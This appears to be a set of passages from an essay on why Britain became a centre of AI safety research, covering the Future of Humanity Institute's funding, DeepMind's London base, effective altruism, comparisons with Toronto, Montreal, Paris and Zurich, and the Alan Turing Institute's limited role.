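James Martin's gift, which paid for FHI, was less of an accident than the story of the donors' dinner suggests. Ough writes that Bostrom had met Martin some time in the early 2000s, and Martin put him in a documentary in 2006. Martin wanted to fund research on the future at Oxford in any case. Luck mattered more in the timing, because hardly anyone else in 2005 would have paid for an institute with no established method, though American donors were looking for such work ten years later. Without Martin, Bostrom would probably have gone on writing at Oxford or elsewhere, but he could not have hired the people who turned his subject into a field.

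DeepMind's location depended on Hassabis's decision not to move to Silicon Valley. Grow London's *Plug into London for AI* quotes the company recalling that many people thought a new AI laboratory had to be there to succeed. The page exists to attract businesses, but the quotation fits Mallaby's account of Peter Thiel's wishes. If Hassabis had given in, the safety team would very likely have developed in California, near OpenAI's, and British ministers would have had a much weaker claim to host a summit on frontier AI. AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the big technology companies, reports that Britain's share of citations to the top 100 recent AI papers falls from 7.2% to 1.9% when DeepMind is excluded.

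The Bay Area strongly attracted organisations that had started elsewhere. The Singularity Institute moved there from Georgia, and GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to effective altruism, moved there from New York. 80,000 Hours moved there too, but returned to London after three years. FHI could not easily move because it was part of a university, and being part of one later became its greatest difficulty.

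Effective altruism overlapped with FHI, since Toby Ord worked at the institute while he helped build the movement. Both grew out of the same group of Oxford philosophers. When Anders Sandberg joined FHI in 2006, he and Bostrom lodged with Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the time. Ough reports that Parfit later called *Superintelligence* a "work of importance".

Without effective altruism, FHI and DeepMind would still have existed, but both would have had fewer applicants, and FHI would not have received most of its later funding. The movement might also have started elsewhere. GiveWell was already comparing charities in America when Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can. British graduates could have joined an American movement and might then have moved to California to work in it.

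### Toronto, Montreal, Paris and Zurich

Toronto had a better claim than Oxford to be a centre of AI. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and his students there, including Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, an image-recognition program that beat its rivals so clearly that researchers around the world turned to neural networks. Yoshua Bengio had an equally prominent group in Montreal. Canada also produced about as many AI safety papers per inhabitant as Britain, by ETO's broad definition of safety. Yet neither Toronto nor Montreal had an organisation on McAleese's list in 2022.

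The difference seems to be that nobody in Toronto or Montreal had founded a centre for AI safety. In 2005 the study of catastrophe from AI was a branch of philosophy, so it could start wherever a philosopher had money and a post, and a strong computer science department was no advantage. Leading computer scientists mostly joined later. Hinton and Bengio headed the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, by which time FHI was eighteen years old. Montreal had the scientists all along, but it got a safety research organisation only after Bengio made the subject a priority and founded LawZero there in 2025.

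Switzerland nearly had a founder of its own in Shane Legg, who wrote his warnings about superintelligence there as a doctoral student. He then left for a post in London, where he met Hassabis. Zurich has a leading technical university and many effective altruists for its size, with 25 survey respondents in 2019 against 19 in Paris. London, Oxford and Cambridge had 199 between them. Supporters were evidently not enough without an institution that could employ them.

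These comparisons also help with the more general explanations.

Oxford and Cambridge are close to London. In a comment on *Say nay to the Bay as the default*, a reader argued that a place counts as a single hub if any two people in it could easily meet every week. London, Oxford and Cambridge roughly meet that standard, while Boston, New York and Washington do not, and neither do Toronto and Montreal, which are about 500 kilometres apart. This closeness made an existing centre work better by helping Britain's small groups share staff and seminars. But it can't be what set Britain apart, because Paris has its universities, ministries and companies in one city.

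**The English language.** *Where would we set up the next EA hubs* notes that officials may not want to deal with people who speak only English, particularly in countries such as France and Japan. In Britain, a researcher from Sweden or California could brief a minister without an interpreter. Language also affects where people will move. *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, a survey of people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences, found that 35% saw a better than one-in-four chance of moving to Britain within three years, compared with 28% for Canada and nearly 60% for the United States. France appealed mostly to people who had grown up there or nearby. English therefore helps to explain why the centre formed in Britain rather than in Paris or Zurich, but not why it formed there rather than in Toronto.

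American money explains why the Oxford groups became large, but not why they formed in Britain. Canadians had at least as easy access to American donors as the British did. The donors also arrived late, since Open Philanthropy made its first grant to FHI in 2016, eleven years after the institute opened. Their money would have gone elsewhere if there had been nothing in Oxford to support.

**The British state could act quickly.** Rishi Sunak could set up a taskforce, choose its head and call a summit within a few months, without new legislation. Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* dates the British taskforce to April 2023 and its American counterpart to February 2024. But the French president can also act quickly, and a Canadian prime minister with a majority has much the same powers as a British one. France and Canada both joined the international network of AI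 safety institutes when it began in 2024, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

The government also got involved last, when Britain already had its 83 researchers. Its involvement cannot explain the cluster, though it does explain why Britain had the first government body for testing advanced AI. The government still depended on the people already there. Hogarth could bring in Yarin Gal from Oxford and David Krueger from Cambridge without asking either to move country. A French or Canadian minister with the same powers and £100 million would have had to recruit from much further away.

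The founders and the movement that followed them are therefore the best-supported explanation. English was probably necessary for a centre with so many foreign staff and donors. The other advantages made the centre larger or more useful to the government. With only four places to compare, and one success, the evidence cannot rule out another cause unique to Britain.

### How British was it?

A sceptic could describe the cluster as an American project based in Britain. American donors supplied about two-thirds of the grants to the Oxford and Cambridge groups after 2015, and Google owned DeepMind. Many of the leading people were foreign, including Bostrom, Sandberg, Legg and Tallinn. In one survey of effective altruists, 34% of those living in Britain had come from another country, compared with 12% of those living in the United States. GovAI is now an American non-profit with a British subsidiary.

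This dependence had drawbacks. The AI Now Institute notes that Britain lacks the investment institutions to back companies like DeepMind at home, and that its share of the world's computing capacity had fallen to 1.4%, tenth in the world and behind Italy and Finland. DeepMind sold itself to Google partly to get computing power. In a 2018 essay, five years before he ran the taskforce, Ian Hogarth asked whether the government should have blocked the sale. In October 2026 Nvidia, the American chipmaker, announced $250 million for British AI safety research. *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026) reported fears that the money would tie Britain more closely to American technology.

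Ideas and people also moved from Britain to the Bay Area. Musk and Altman praised *Superintelligence* before they founded OpenAI. Jan Leike went from FHI to DeepMind, then led alignment at OpenAI and now works at Anthropic. At FHI, Katja Grace, with Owain Evans and others, began the project that became AI Impacts. It studies what experts expect from AI, and the table counts it under the Bay Area. Developers still use TruthfulQA, a test that Evans designed with two colleagues.

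It is hard to say whether the British or the American side influenced the other first. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had worked on the same problems since before FHI opened, and Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky had alarmed, took his concerns to Cambridge. The ideas belonged to a small international circle that had met largely online. Britain gave some of its members salaries, offices and the name of an old university, which made it much easier for them to get a hearing in Parliament and to be taken seriously by officials and computer scientists.

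### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's official centre for AI, had little to do with this growth. The government and a group of leading universities set it up in 2015, and Ritchie and colleagues quote its mission "to make great leaps in the development and use of data science" and AI. It does not appear on McAleese's list. Its best-documented part in government policy was the AI Standards Hub, which ministers announced in their 2021 strategy as a joint project to help set international standards, work that belongs to the assurance tradition.

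The institute was absent partly because its mission was to promote the use of AI, which gave it no obvious reason to study whether future AI might escape control. Most senior British researchers also thought the danger remote. Nick Jennings told MPs so in 2016, and Michael Wooldridge's evidence persuaded the Lords to set AGI aside in 2018. Hardly any academic would have lost standing by ignoring the subject, but FHI's staff had spent years trying to build their reputations on it.

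In 2023, ministers built a new team to test frontier models instead of turning to the Turing Institute, and gave the team more than twice what they had promised the institute for its first five years. A tenth of the institute's promised annual budget, about £840,000, would have been more than double FHI's early income. It would also have paid for researchers who did not depend on effective altruist donors and had less reason to share those donors' assumptions.
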